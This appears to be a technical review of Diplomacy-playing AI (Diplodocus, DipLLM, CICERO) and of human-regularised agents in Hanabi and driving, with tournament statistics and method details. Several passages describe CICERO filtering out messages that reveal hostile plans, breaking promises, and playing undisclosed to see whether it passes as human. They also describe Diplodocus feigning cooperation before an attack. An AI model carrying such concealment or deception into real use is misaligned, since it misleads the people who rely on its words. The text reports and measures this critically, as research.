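In the tournament, 62 people, from beginners to experts, played 200 no-press games, each with one agent and six humans. Four agents played 50 games each. The players were anonymous and knew that one of the seven was a program, but not which. They had five minutes per turn. To keep games short, the organisers gave each game a 20% chance of ending at the start of every game year from 1909 to 1912, and a 40% chance from 1913. They paid people by the hour to discourage collusion, so nobody earned more by playing better.

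The table ranks the 39 people and four agents who played at least five games.

| Rank by Elo | Player | Elo | Average score (± standard error) | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diplodocus-High | 181 | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
| 2 | human | 162 | 25% ± 6 | 13 |
| 3 | Diplodocus-Low | 152 | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| 4 | human | 138 | 22% ± 9 | 7 |
| 5 | human | 136 | 22% ± 3 | 57 |
| 6 | BRBot | 119 | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
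| 7 | human | 102 | 18% ± 8 | 8 |
| 8 | human | 96 | 17% ± 3 | 51 |
| 32 | DORA | −20 | 13% ± 3 | 50 |
| 43 | human | −187 | 1% ± 1 | 7 |

The two Diplodocus agents had the highest average scores among players with more than two games. Two people had higher averages, one with 35% over two games and the other with 29% in a single game.

Elo ratings adjust for the strength of the opposition and for the country a player drew. The model used here makes a player's expected share of the score proportional to

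exp( (rating + country bonus) / 174 )

so 400 points correspond to a factor of ten. The fitted bonus was +59 for France and −43 for England, which gives France an expected share 1.8 times that of an equally rated England. The 29 points between the two Diplodocus agents correspond to a factor of only 1.18.

Both Diplodocus agents scored about three standard errors above the 14.3% baseline, so they were almost certainly better than the average participant. Bakhtin and colleagues claim that the agents played at an expert level within this mixed group, but say the results don't show that they are better than the best humans. The second-ranked person scored only two points less than Diplodocus-High, with a standard error of six.

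The tournament doesn't show whether Diplodocus is stronger than BRBot either. The gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot is four points, with a standard error of nearly six. Each agent would need to play about 400 games for a gap of that size to reach two standard errors. The games among programs give clearer evidence for Diplodocus, but they include no people.

DORA, which was trained by self-play from scratch, did better in this tournament than its record among programs might suggest. Scores in a game add up to 100%, so the people in the tournament averaged about 13%, the same as DORA. SearchBot's earlier 26.6% on webDiplomacy is close to Diplodocus's score, but it came against different opponents. In the games among programs, SearchBot scored 7%, though with older networks.

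The contractor who ran the tournament also ended roughly the first 80 games earlier than instructed. The agents had trained for the intended ending rule, and nobody knows how much the change affected the scores. Anonymity kept people from ganging up on the program, but also from learning its habits from one game to the next, as regular opponents in Diplomacy would.

### What experts saw in its play

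Three expert players reviewed tournament games without knowing which agent was which. Each received seven games per agent, one for each power, and no two experts saw the same games. All three chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which version. Two thought Diplodocus-Low was the strongest, while the third called it very weak.

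The experts' criticism of the other agents fits how those agents learned. DORA started conflicts with too many neighbours and didn't allow for the possibility that people would retaliate out of spite. BRBot signalled friendship to everyone, sometimes with nonsensical support orders, which one expert thought made the signals worthless. Such orders may have worked on the imitation network that BRBot trained against.

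Dharna and colleagues collected recollections of Diplodocus from Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who played against it. He is also one of the authors of the CICERO paper, and so not a disinterested witness. He remembers several moves that experienced players would avoid:

- As Germany, usually an army power, it built mainly fleets and attacked Scandinavia. This left its western border open to France, but most French players didn't attack because they saw no threat in a German navy.
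- As Italy, it moved into one of Zijlstra's home centres in Austria, normally an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly supported his units to hold, which he took as an offer to cooperate. Once he had left himself slightly open, it launched a crippling attack.
- As England, it gave up its entire homeland, and with it the ability to build new units. It later fought its way back and finished in a very strong position.

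These are remembered highlights, without a count of how often such moves failed. The expert who rated Diplodocus-Low as very weak complained about similar play, saying that the agent abandoned its own position for adventures that mostly failed. The expert mentioned an England whose forces were away in Portugal.

Diplodocus could play unusual moves despite being trained to stay near human behaviour because the constraint on its own orders was weak. At λ = 0.0001, an order that people choose a thousand times less often than another becomes equally likely if its expected score is only 0.0007 higher. At λ = 0.1, the difference would have to be 0.69. The anchor mainly shaped what Diplodocus expected of others, and accurate predictions of what people will do can make an unusual plan attractive. The German naval opening, for example, is a good choice only if French players usually leave Germany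 alone.

The penalty also applies to one turn at a time, so a series of ordinary choices can form a rare strategy. If people playing Germany built a fleet 30% of the time, independently each time, fewer than 1% of them would build four in a row.

Dharna and colleagues offer another explanation, that reinforcement learning maximises average results while people guard against the worst case. If a cautious opening always scores 30%, and a bold one scores 65% half the time and nothing otherwise, the bold one averages 32.5%, so a program trained on the average learns to play it. Zijlstra's reaction fits this explanation. He now moves earlier towards defensible areas such as Scandinavia and Iberia, but still avoids the full German opening because he hates the thought of throwing away a good game, even if his average might rise. Nobody has tested how much each explanation contributes.

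Diplodocus computes its orders afresh each turn and stores no promise or plan between turns, so it could have attacked Austria without planning to deceive. It may have supported Zijlstra's units when that scored well and attacked when the position made attacking better. One of the expert reviewers thought that Diplodocus-Low reconsidered its alliances every turn. The value network could still have learned that friendly moves tend to create openings to attack.

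### Hanabi with human partners

Jacob and colleagues had tested piKL in Hanabi only with copies of the program. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried a related method with people. They first used penalised search with several values of λ to generate games at different skill levels, and trained a model of human players on those games. They then trained a best response to that model, with a small penalty for departing from the original imitation policy. During play, a further search corrected serious mistakes while staying close to this best response.

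In the first experiment, 56 people of mixed ability each played with a human expert, the new agent and a simpler agent, which was trained as a best response to an imitation model without the penalty. The partners were strangers and couldn't discuss conventions. A team that loses all its lives scores zero.

| Partner | Average score, all 56 people | Average score, the 14 experts among them |
|---|---|---|
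| Human expert | 14.5 ± 1.5 | 23.1 ± 0.6 |
| Simpler agent | 16.7 ± 1.3 | 16.9 ± 2.4 |
| Human-regularised agent | 17.2 ± 1.3 | 19.3 ± 2.1 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that their agent was a better partner for strangers than human experts were, but the 2.6-point difference is only about 1.4 standard errors if one treats the two sets of games as independent. Experts did better with other experts, probably because they share well-known conventions.

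In the second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. They averaged 22.2 points with the regularised agent and 21.2 with the simpler one (p = 0.097), and reached the perfect score of 25 in 32% and 23% of games respectively (p = 0.058). Both differences favour the regularised agent, but neither is significant at the usual 5% level. The budget was too small to test the three components separately.

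Experiments like these are expensive, so *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) instead provides stand-in Hanabi partners built from human games, but acknowledges that they still need to be validated through direct play with people.

### Driving among recorded humans

Drivers also rely on shared conventions, and cars trained by self-play can develop different ones. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) added a penalty for departing from an imitation policy trained on 30 minutes of human driving. The penalty was the KL divergence from the human policy to the agent's policy, the reverse of the direction used in piKL. The table gives results from 10,000 simulated traffic scenes not used in training.

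| Training | Collisions among copies | Collisions among recorded drivers | Goals reached among recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 14.1% | 14.4% | 44.0% |
| Self-play without a penalty | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67.4% |
| Self-play with a penalty | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76.3% |

The penalty made little difference when the agent drove among copies of itself, but it nearly halved collisions with recorded human traffic. In that traffic, it also raised the share of the agent's cars that left the road from 7.0% to 9.3%. The recorded cars follow fixed paths and can't react, so the test measures only part of what coordinating with real drivers would require.

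*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* repeated the idea with far more self-play. With an anchor trained on 30 minutes of human data, collisions that were the agent's fault fell from 2.1% to 0.7%. More data hardly helped after that: the rate was 1.4% with ten minutes, 0.6% with three hours and 0.8% with thirty hours. A leading imitation method trained on the full 52-day dataset had a 1.6% rate. In the 200 hardest scenes, the regularised agents' rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. These tests also used recorded or rule-based traffic.

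### A language model as a Diplomacy player

Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, returned to no-press Diplomacy with a fine-tuned language model. The model reads a description of the board and writes orders for one unit at a time, taking into account the orders it has already given. It therefore never has to choose among trillions of combinations at once. The probability of a full set of orders is the product of the probabilities at each step:

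π(a₁, …, a_D) = π(a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁) · … · π(a_D | a₁, …, a_D₋₁)

where D is the number of units. The training data came from games played by DipNet. For each position, piKL-Hedge computed the expected scores of candidate orders, with DipNet as the anchor. Fine-tuning then gave more weight to orders with a higher combined value of score and closeness to the anchor. The language model thus learns to reproduce the result of a penalised search without having to run one during play.

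Xu and colleagues report that DipLLM outperformed CICERO in no-press play with 1.5% of the training data. That percentage is approximate because the CICERO paper doesn't give an exact amount of data, so they estimated it from CICERO's GPU use. The comparison also leaves out negotiation, which was CICERO's main purpose.

Their equilibrium guarantee covers only two-player zero-sum games. They argue that such results carry over to games with more players, citing the DORA paper among others, although two separately trained DORA agents each did badly in games with copies of the other.

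## How does CICERO turn a plan into messages?

Unlike Diplodocus and DipLLM, CICERO negotiates with the other players, so its messages have to fit its orders, and its orders have to take account of what the others have written. It uses piKL's search, but its anchor policy takes the conversation as input as well as the board. The orders this search produces then guide a language model that writes the messages.

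Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate this in the CICERO paper with a position in which CICERO plays France. France and England are fighting, and both would do better to stop. An English fleet holds the English Channel, while France has armies in Kiel and Holland and a fleet within reach of Edinburgh. CICERO has just asked England, "Do you want to call this fight off?", and suggested that England concentrate on Russia while France concentrates on Italy.

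Meta's *CICERO* (2022), the company's announcement of the system, divides the work that follows into four steps:

1. An imitation policy makes a first prediction of every power's orders from the board and the conversation.
2. Search improves this prediction. CICERO uses the result to choose its own orders and the orders it would like the recipient of a message to give. Together these form the intent.
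3. The language model writes several candidate messages that fit the intent.
4. Filters discard faulty candidates, and CICERO sends one of the rest.

CICERO recomputes its intents whenever it sends or receives a message. At the end of the turn, it plays the orders it computed last.

### The data and the language model

Bakhtin and colleagues obtained 125,261 games from webDiplomacy. Of these, 40,408 include dialogue, totaling 12.9 million messages, or about 320 per game. The games without dialogue still helped train the networks that predict orders.

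The language model has 2.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It first learned to restore garbled passages of internet text, and then to predict each of the Diplomacy messages from the sender's view of the game. That view included all of the sender's conversations, the board, recent orders and the sender's rating on a scale from one to five. During play, CICERO always sets the rating to five so the model imitates better players.

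Such a model writes what a good player might write in the same position. But it has no information about the orders CICERO will give, so it could offer England peace on a turn when CICERO plans to attack.

### Predicting players who have talked

CICERO's orders for France depend on how England replies. In one version, England agrees to leave the Channel if the French fleet returns to the North Atlantic. CICERO then predicts with 85% probability that England will withdraw, so it pulls its fleet back and starts moving its armies away from the coast. In another version, England replies that it can't trust France. CICERO then predicts an English attack with about 90% probability, so it sends the fleet against Edinburgh and keeps the armies on the coast to defend.

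England could also try to take advantage of the offer by agreeing to leave only if France moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. The search rejects the army moves because they would leave France too vulnerable, so CICERO withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies where they are.

An imitation policy without search is easy to fool with messages that refer to agreements nobody made. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the policy assigns a 94% probability to England convoying an army to Norway. After Russia thanks England for agreeing to convoy the army to Belgium, an agreement England never made, the policy assigns an 85% probability to Belgium. In human games, players mostly send such thanks after a real agreement, so the network has learned to treat the thanks as a sign of one. Search corrects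 the error because it also accounts for the value of each order to the player who gives it.

CICERO accounts for possible lies when it predicts other players' moves, without separately judging whether a message is deceptive. If England promises to leave the Channel but would gain a lot by staying, piKL raises the predicted probability that England stays.

The search covers 35 sets of orders for each power. To choose them, CICERO draws 30 from the imitation policy and adds the 30 that a policy trained through self-play rates highest among up to 1,024 further samples. It then keeps the 35 that are most likely under the imitation policy. The self-play policy can add strong orders that people tend to overlook, but the last step removes those that are too unlikely given the conversation.

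### One search for each conversation

Diplodocus runs a single search over all seven powers, which would cause problems in a game with private messages. If CICERO, playing Italy, tells Austria that it will move to Venice, a single search would let France respond to a plan that France has never heard of. The search would also miss deals between other powers, because it treats their orders as independent of one another.

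CICERO avoids the first error by running a separate search with each of the other six powers. In the search with England, the anchor policies for both sides depend on the board and on the conversation between France and England alone. Each of the 256 rounds goes as follows:

1. France and England each draw a λ and then a set of orders, as in DiL-piKL.
2. The policy from self-play fills in orders for the other five powers, given those two.
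3. The value network scores the resulting position for France and England.

The λ values run from 0.001 to 0.3 in six steps, covering both players who do nearly what the conversation suggests and players who depart from that for a small gain. Brown and colleagues scale up the values in positions where the outcome is very uncertain, because people seemed to react less to small differences in score there. They also multiply all the values by ten on the first turn, for the same reason that Diplodocus used higher values then.

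The six searches produce six separate predictions, which CICERO then combines. It draws 1,000 joint actions from them, each with one set of orders per power, and gives each joint action a the weight

w(a) = P(a) / [P(a₁) · P(a₂) · … ]

where P is the policy from self-play. The numerator is the probability that the powers give these orders together, and the denominator is what that probability would be if they acted independently. Orders that fit together get a weight above one.

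Suppose that CICERO plays Italy, and that Germany can support a French army into either the Ruhr or Munich. CICERO's searches predict that France moves to the Ruhr 80% of the time and that Germany is equally likely to support either move. The policy from self-play gives each matching pair of orders a probability of 45% and each mismatched pair 5%. Each order on its own then has a probability of 50%, so the weight is 0.45/(0.5 × 0.5) = 1.8 for a matching pair and 0.05/(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.2 for a mismatched one.

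| France moves to | Germany supports a move to | Separate predictions | Weight | Combined prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruhr | Ruhr | 0.40 | 1.8 | 0.72 |
| Ruhr | Munich | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Munich | Ruhr | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Munich | Munich | 0.10 | 1.8 | 0.18 |

The probability that the two orders match rises from 50% to 90%, although CICERO has seen none of the messages between France and Germany.

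CICERO then picks the orders a with the highest value of

u(a) + λ · ln τ(a)

u(a) is the expected score of the orders a against the combined prediction, and τ(a) is the probability the imitation policy assigns to a, given the conversation. This is the piKL objective for a player who chooses a single set of orders, since a policy that always plays a has a KL divergence of −ln τ(a) from the imitation policy.

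For this last step λ is 0.003, near the low end of the range in the searches. Suppose that, after a friendly exchange with England, the imitation policy assigns a probability of 60% to a French withdrawal and 1% to an attack on Edinburgh. The second term is then higher for the withdrawal by 0.003 · ln 60, or 0.012. CICERO therefore attacks only if it expects a final score more than 1.2 percentage points higher than it would get by withdrawing.

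### Self-play without conversations

All of these searches rely on a value network, and one trained only on human games performs poorly. The data contain only about 100,000 final results, and a final result is weak evidence of the value of a position many turns earlier. Self-play can supply more games, but in full-press Diplomacy the players would have to talk to each other, and generating millions of conversations would take far too much computation.

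Bakhtin and colleagues avoided this by letting the human data stand in for the talk. When France and Germany make a deal, their orders fit together, and a network that predicts the orders of all seven powers jointly will learn how often this happens. It never needs to see the messages. The method, Correlated and Shared piKL or CoShar piKL, uses this joint imitation policy as a single anchor for all players:

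π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp( [Q₁(a₁) + Q₂(a₂) + … + Q₇(a₇)] / λ )

where a is now a joint action, τ(a) its probability under the joint anchor, and Qᵢ(aᵢ) the expected score that player i gets from their own part of it.

In the Ruhr and Munich example, suppose that people's orders match 90% of the time, split evenly between the two provinces. Separate anchors would reflect only that each player chooses each province half the time. With equal scores, the two powers' orders would match in only half of the games, and self-play would undervalue positions with a good ally. The joint anchor preserves the 90% match rate. If moving to the Ruhr is worth 0.02 more to France and λ is 0.03, the probability of that move rises from 50% to 66%. The probability that Germany supports it rises to 63%, and the orders still match 90% of the time.

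Computing the formula exactly isn't feasible, because seven powers with 35 options each have 64 billion joint actions. The training loop instead samples joint actions from separate piKL policies and reweights them by the joint anchor, much as CICERO does during play. It then moves the policy network a small step towards the result. The anchor stays fixed throughout, as it did for Diplodocus.

Brown and colleagues compared the resulting value network with one trained by Diplodocus's method. Standard errors are about one point.

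| Value network | Score alone among six coordinating imitators | Score among search agents acting independently |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus's method | 47% | 26% |
| CICERO's method | 55% | 22% |

The new network did better when the other players coordinated and worse when they didn't, which suggests it had learned something about coordination rather than just becoming stronger overall. The coordinating opponents were programs that drew their orders from a joint imitation policy, so the test depends on that policy capturing how people coordinate.

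### Labelling messages with intents

Bakhtin and colleagues trained the language model to follow a plan by pairing messages with plans, which they call intents. They define a message's intent as the orders that the sender and recipient would most likely give, on this turn and the next few, if nobody sent another message. The website doesn't record intents, so they had to label every message in the training data.

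The orders that players went on to give are unreliable labels for their messages because the two often don't match. A player may have lied, or a later message may have changed the plan. If England promised to support France and then attacked, a language model trained with the real orders as labels would learn that a planned attack goes with a friendly promise.

The researchers therefore trained a separate network, the intent model, to predict orders from dialogue, and left suspected lies out of its training data. To find those, they used a dialogue model to estimate how likely some player would be to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". The score for a turn t is

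L = max over players i and j of Σ P(i sends m to j | position at turn t + 1, dialogue of turn t), summed over a list of such complaints m

The CICERO team removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores and called the rest the "truthful" subset, though the scores are a model's guesses about complaints and nobody checked the turns one by one.

For the second problem, the intent model sees the conversation only up to the message that needs a label. The researchers also add an invented line from each player saying they have entered the orders, which signals that the two agree. If France tells England that the French army in Belgium is moving to Holland, and England answers that it will support the move, the label contains both orders, whatever happened later.

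The table shows how often the predicted orders contained the ones a message was about, tested on 194 hand-labelled messages as each improvement was added.

| Intent model | Match with the hand labels |
|---|---|
| Basic version | 77% |
| Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy messages | 87% |
| With added lines of agreement | 93% |
| Without the turns suspected of lies | 97% |

Removing suspected lies accounts for about eight of the 194 messages, less of the gain than the other two steps. The language model still learned from all the human messages, including the lies. A false promise in the training data is labeled with the promised orders, so the model learns to write messages that match the orders it receives.

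### Choosing what to propose

During play, the search produces the intent. CICERO's part of the intent is the set of orders it currently plans to give, whoever receives the message. Bakhtin and colleagues write that this choice maximises honesty and the ability to coordinate, but can also give away plans an opponent could exploit. The choice also causes a technical problem, because people seldom announce attacks to their victims, so the language model has few examples to learn from when the intent is hostile.

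The recipient's part of the intent consists of the orders that would give CICERO the highest expected score, chosen from those that are likely enough under two policies. One policy is the piKL prediction for the recipient. The other is a network that predicts what people would talk about at this point in the conversation. Orders qualify if each policy gives them at least a tenth of the probability it gives its most likely orders. If none qualify, CICERO uses the network's most likely orders.

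With invented numbers for England, the choice could look like this:

| English orders | piKL prediction | Likely topic of a message | CICERO's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the Channel | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Withdraw to the North Sea | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Withdraw and attack Russia | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Let France take London | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

The thresholds are 0.05 in the second column and 0.06 in the third. Giving up London meets neither threshold, so CICERO proposes that England withdraw and attack Russia. The piKL prediction also gives weight to orders that are good for England, which favours proposals that benefit both sides. CICERO chooses the deal that suits it best among those England might plausibly accept, rather than looking for the fairest one.

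CICERO bases its intent for later turns on imitation alone, because the position will probably have changed by then and planning ahead would take too long.

The messages change with the intents. Bakhtin and colleagues show this by giving the model different plans for the same English position. The model asks France for support when the plan is to convoy an army to Belgium with French help, and offers support when the plan is to help France take Belgium.

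Another network decides whether to write to a player. It learned from human messaging habits, but the average player writes too little, since the top 5% of players send almost two and a half times as many messages per turn. Brown and colleagues therefore added rules that make CICERO write more often. For example, it tries to write to everyone at the start of each turn in the first two years, and to any player whose support its plan involves.

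CICERO had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and writing one message took 10 to 30 seconds on a machine with eight GPUs. Each conversation with another power ran on its own machine. If Russia sent a message while CICERO was writing to England, the writing wasn't interrupted, so the message to England could be slightly out of date.

### Do the messages fit the plan?

Two expert players rated unfiltered messages from three models for 126 positions from human games. The models were CICERO's, a version that received no intents, and a version that received only the conversation, without the board or the intents. Perplexity, in the last column, measures how poorly a model predicts what people wrote, so lower is better.

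| Model receives | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% | 8.02 |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% | 7.94 |
| Conversation, board and intents | 87% | 93% | 37% | 7.70 |

Giving the model the board state mainly reduced false statements about the position. Adding intents mainly improved agreement with the plan, by about ten percentage points, or 2.4 standard errors if the two sets of ratings are assumed to be independent. The share of high-quality messages also rose from 29% to 37%, but this could be chance.

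Even when the model saw only the conversation, its messages were consistent with the plan three times out of four, probably because many messages commit the sender to very little. The 93% therefore means that about nine of 126 messages conflicted with CICERO's plan, not that nearly all of them described it.

The raters had also co-written the paper, and they chose positions they found interesting. They knew that a program had written all the messages, but not which version had written each one.

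### Filters

CICERO sent an average of 128 messages per game. At that rate, even rare mistakes would occur several times, and a single absurd message can lose CICERO an ally. Every candidate message therefore has to pass a series of filters.

The first filter looks for nonsense, such as a reference to a move that never happened. It consists of 16 classifiers, which are networks trained to tell real messages from damaged copies. The researchers made some copies by replacing the name of a province or a power, and others by blanking out half of the words and letting a weaker model fill the gaps without seeing the board. Two classifiers specialise in numbers and in negations, because the language model often miscounted units and confused "can" with "can't". The filter rejects a message if any of the 16 classifiers gives it a high enough probability of being nonsense.

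On 362 messages that experts had labelled, this filter caught 83% of the nonsense. On the larger set used for tuning, it caught 90% of the nonsense but rejected 63% of all messages. Only 24% were nonsense, so it threw out more than half of the sensible ones. Replacing a rejected message mainly takes computing time, since the model can write another, but the filter could have left CICERO sending only short, safe messages. The researchers checked for this and found that the filter lowered the median message length by 7% in one test set, and by less than 2% among messages of at least 30 characters.

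The next filter is meant to remove messages that contradict CICERO's planned orders. A model that predicts orders from dialogue estimates the probability of those orders with and without the new message. If the message lowers the probability by more than 0.005, CICERO discards it. For example, if CICERO plans to attack Edinburgh, a promise to withdraw the fleet should lower the probability of the attack enough for the message to be discarded.

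Bakhtin and colleagues report that this filter catches 65% of contradictions. This is based on 1,013 messages from an early version of the agent, only 20 of which were contradictory, and the filter caught 13 of those. The 95% interval is about 43% to 82%, and the researchers had set the threshold on the same messages. The filter also removed 24% of the consistent messages, or about 240. An expert who looked at five games between copies of CICERO found that most of the blocked messages were not clearly inconsistent, though they were often poor or "generic waffle".

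Neither filter reliably catches contradictions between CICERO's messages. In a test game that Meta published, CICERO played Austria and asked Italy to move to Venice. It later told Italy that it didn't like the move, and Italy pointed out that CICERO had asked for it.

The third filter screens for messages that would hurt CICERO's position, in particular by revealing an attack. For each of eight candidate messages, CICERO reruns the search with the recipient as if it had already sent the message. It then computes the expected score of its planned orders against the recipient's new policy. In this calculation, the recipient can react to the message but doesn't otherwise know the plan.

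Suppose that an attack on Edinburgh is worth 0.24 to France if England leaves it undefended and 0.18 if England defends. After a vague message, England defends 30% of the time, and the plan is worth

0.7 · 0.24 + 0.3 · 0.18 = 0.222

After a message that mentions Edinburgh, England defends 80% of the time, and the plan is worth only 0.192. The filter applies when the best and worst candidate messages differ in value by at least 0.007, or by a factor of 1.1, which was intended to happen about 15% of the time. CICERO then drops the three worst candidates and picks one of the other five at random. So although CICERO always conditions its messages on its real plan, it tends not to send messages that reveal a hostile plan.

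In 127 situations, experts compared a message that passed this filter with one that failed. When they had a preference, they chose the message that passed 62% of the time, a statistically significant difference from the 50% expected by chance. The researchers removed only the worst candidates because they didn't trust the estimates enough to always send the best one.

*Should I Trust You?* (2025), by other researchers, applies CICERO's value function to incoming messages to help human players spot proposals that are too good to be true.

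Simple rules catch remaining problems, including exact repetitions, strings of very short messages, insults, and about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone", that tend to introduce claims about a life outside the game. In a sample of 1,330 raw messages from games with people, these rules removed about 15%, mostly for being too short.

### Plans that last one turn

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that CICERO models dialogue only through its effect on the current turn's orders. It has no model of how a message might change a relationship over the rest of the game. For instance, the filter for harmful messages accounts for what England will do this turn if France sends a message, but not for whether England will still believe France three turns later.

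The value network takes the board and the recent orders as input, but none of the messages. If CICERO tells England that it will withdraw and then attacks, the network's estimate can reflect the risk of retaliation, because attacks tend to lead to retaliation in the positions it was trained on. But the network can't distinguish an attack that breaks a promise from one that England had every reason to expect. CICERO accounts for England's anger only after the attack, once England complains and the imitation policy, which takes messages as input, predicts more hostile orders.

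Intents also limit what CICERO can say strategically, because they consist only of orders for two players. The language model imitates people, so its messages include questions, reasons and gossip about third parties, but the search can't choose any of these. In the French example, CICERO can plan to withdraw its fleet and propose that England withdraw too, but it can't plan to ask England first what Russia has been offering. The researchers considered richer intents, such as a particular tone or the orders of a third power, but these are harder to label in human messages and for the search to choose.

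## Did CICERO win by its words or by its moves?

CICERO combines a planner with a language model, so a good result could come from its orders, its messages or both. Its makers tested the whole system against people, and other researchers later tried to measure the effect of the messages separately.

### The 2022 league

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, CICERO played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn (a format called blitz), and games ended after the game year 1908. Bakhtin and colleagues report that CICERO sent 5,277 messages and averaged 25.8% of the score, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. Because the scores in a game add up to 100%, a higher score for CICERO lowers its opponents' average, so the 14.3% baseline is a fairer comparison. If CICERO's results varied from game to game as much as Diplodocus's did, its average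 has a standard error of 4 or 5 points. CICERO was therefore very probably better than the league's average player, but 40 games are too few to measure the margin precisely.

CICERO also ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played five or more. It had few regular players to beat, since the full list of scores in Brown and colleagues shows that 37 of the 82 people played only once and 18 played at least five games. The best of those 18 averaged 35.1% over 11 games, nine percentage points more than CICERO. CICERO also won an eight-game tournament within the league, which ranked its 21 participants by their best three games out of at most six. That rule favours participants who play often, and only six played at least five games.

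The website told its users that it took part in AI research, but nobody told the players that a particular game included an AI. Brown and colleagues say this was because they wanted to see whether CICERO could pass as a person, and because they expected players who knew about it to favour or shun it. In earlier no-press games, several players had tried to find the program so they could attack it. No player's messages during the league games showed suspicion of an AI, though one player voiced a suspicion about one of CICERO's accounts in a chat after a game.

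CICERO may have benefited from fast games and from opponents not knowing it was a program. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI, argues in *On the Diplomacy AI* that five minutes gives a person very little time to think but hardly limits the program. He adds that the program can calmly pursue its own interests after a betrayal, and that rivals who knew this would betray it more readily. Bakhtin and colleagues, who built CICERO, suspect that time pressure kept players from noticing its mistakes, and they expect longer negotiations to be harder for it.

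Zvi Mowshowitz, who had played a single tournament game, called CICERO's tactics mediocre in a blog post, based on one sample game. One of CICERO's authors, a strong tournament player, objected in the comments that experts rated the tactics as extremely strong and saw more room for improvement in the dialogue. Mowshowitz added notes to his post pointing readers to the objections.

### Silencing CICERO among programs

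Without sending messages, Diplodocus averaged 26% to 27% against people, about the same as CICERO. But everyone in those games was silent, so the result doesn't show how a silent player would do among people who talk. CICERO's makers never ran that test with people. Brown and colleagues ran it with programs, in games where one version of CICERO played against either six imitation agents, which write messages as well as moves, or six ordinary copies of CICERO. Standard errors are at most 1.9 points.

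| Lone agent | Among six imitators | Among six CICEROs |
|---|---|---|
| CICERO | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Sends about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Writes without intents or filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Sends no messages | 13.7% | – |
| Sends no messages and ignores those it receives | 10.8% | 10.5% |

When CICERO played against imitators without sending messages, its score fell by more than half. Messages that took no account of its plan worked at least as well as its normal ones, so the content mattered far less than the amount it wrote. In human games, players who write to each other often may tend to be allies, and an imitator could have learned to respond to the writing itself. Brown and colleagues warn that imitators may be a poor test of changes to the dialogue for this reason. Six CICEROs were harder to win over by talking, but an agent that neither wrote nor read messages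 still scored almost four points lower against them, a drop too large to put down to chance.

For the league games, Brown and colleagues compared the orders CICERO finally gave with those it would have given at the start of each turn, before any talk. The number of support orders between CICERO and other powers, in either direction, that matched a move actually played rose from 2.1 per game before talk to 2.6 after. The figure for the people it played against was 3.5. Talking thus made CICERO's orders fit other players' plans better. Since the comparison holds the other players' orders fixed, it can't show whether CICERO's words changed what they did.

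### Two dozen games with people who knew

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) set out to measure CICERO's communication itself. They ran 24 games, totaling over 200 player-hours, each with two to four people and copies of CICERO in the remaining seats. Turns lasted ten minutes and games about three hours, and players recruited from Diplomacy forums earned at least $70 per game. The human players knew that a computer was playing and recorded throughout the game which opponents they thought were computers.

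Each person also entered their planned orders before the negotiation began. They marked every message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and every message they received as true or a lie. CICERO can't mark its own lies, but the researchers could log its intents.

To compare words with orders, the researchers used abstract meaning representation (AMR), a notation that records the actions in a sentence and the things involved in them. "I'm moving Sweden to Norway" becomes a move with a starting point and a destination. Annotators labeled 8,878 utterances from earlier human games. About half contained nothing about the play, and only 598 fully described an action, since players leave out whatever the map makes obvious. A language model trained on these annotations then converted the messages from the new games into AMR. Its output scored 66.6 out of 100 for overlap with the human annotations,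 up from 22.8 before the Diplomacy training.

A program could then apply two definitions. A broken promise, which Wongkamjan and colleagues call a broken commitment, occurs when a player announces or agrees to an action that is missing from that player's final orders. Persuasion occurs when player i suggests an action a to player j and

a is in j's final orders, but not in the orders j had planned before the negotiation

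Suppose England suggests that Germany move to Sweden. If Germany had planned to move to the North Sea but goes to Sweden instead, England has persuaded it. If Germany agrees to move to Sweden but attacks Norway, Germany has broken a promise.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken promises, per message | Attempts at persuasion that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to a person | 6,960 | 0.76% | 10.9% |
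| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 0.57% | 7.0% |
| Person to CICERO | 5,151 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Person to person | 2,276 | 1.5% | 21.1% |

People and CICERO tried to persuade equally often, in about 8% of their messages. People succeeded with other people about twice as often as CICERO did. The persuasion detector is fairly reliable. When checked by hand, 81% of the cases it flagged were real, and it found 72% of the real cases.

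The figures for broken promises are much weaker. In a sample of 4,792 messages, the detector flagged 39, but experts accepted only 20 of these, and it missed another 8. One player wrote "I will do that if Serbia gets dislodged", and the detector classified this as a promise to move to Serbia. False alarms came to 0.4% of messages, more than half of CICERO's measured rate of broken promises. CICERO also writes about twice as much as a person does, and the number of broken promises per player per game is nearly the same, at 1.3 for CICERO and 1.4 for people.

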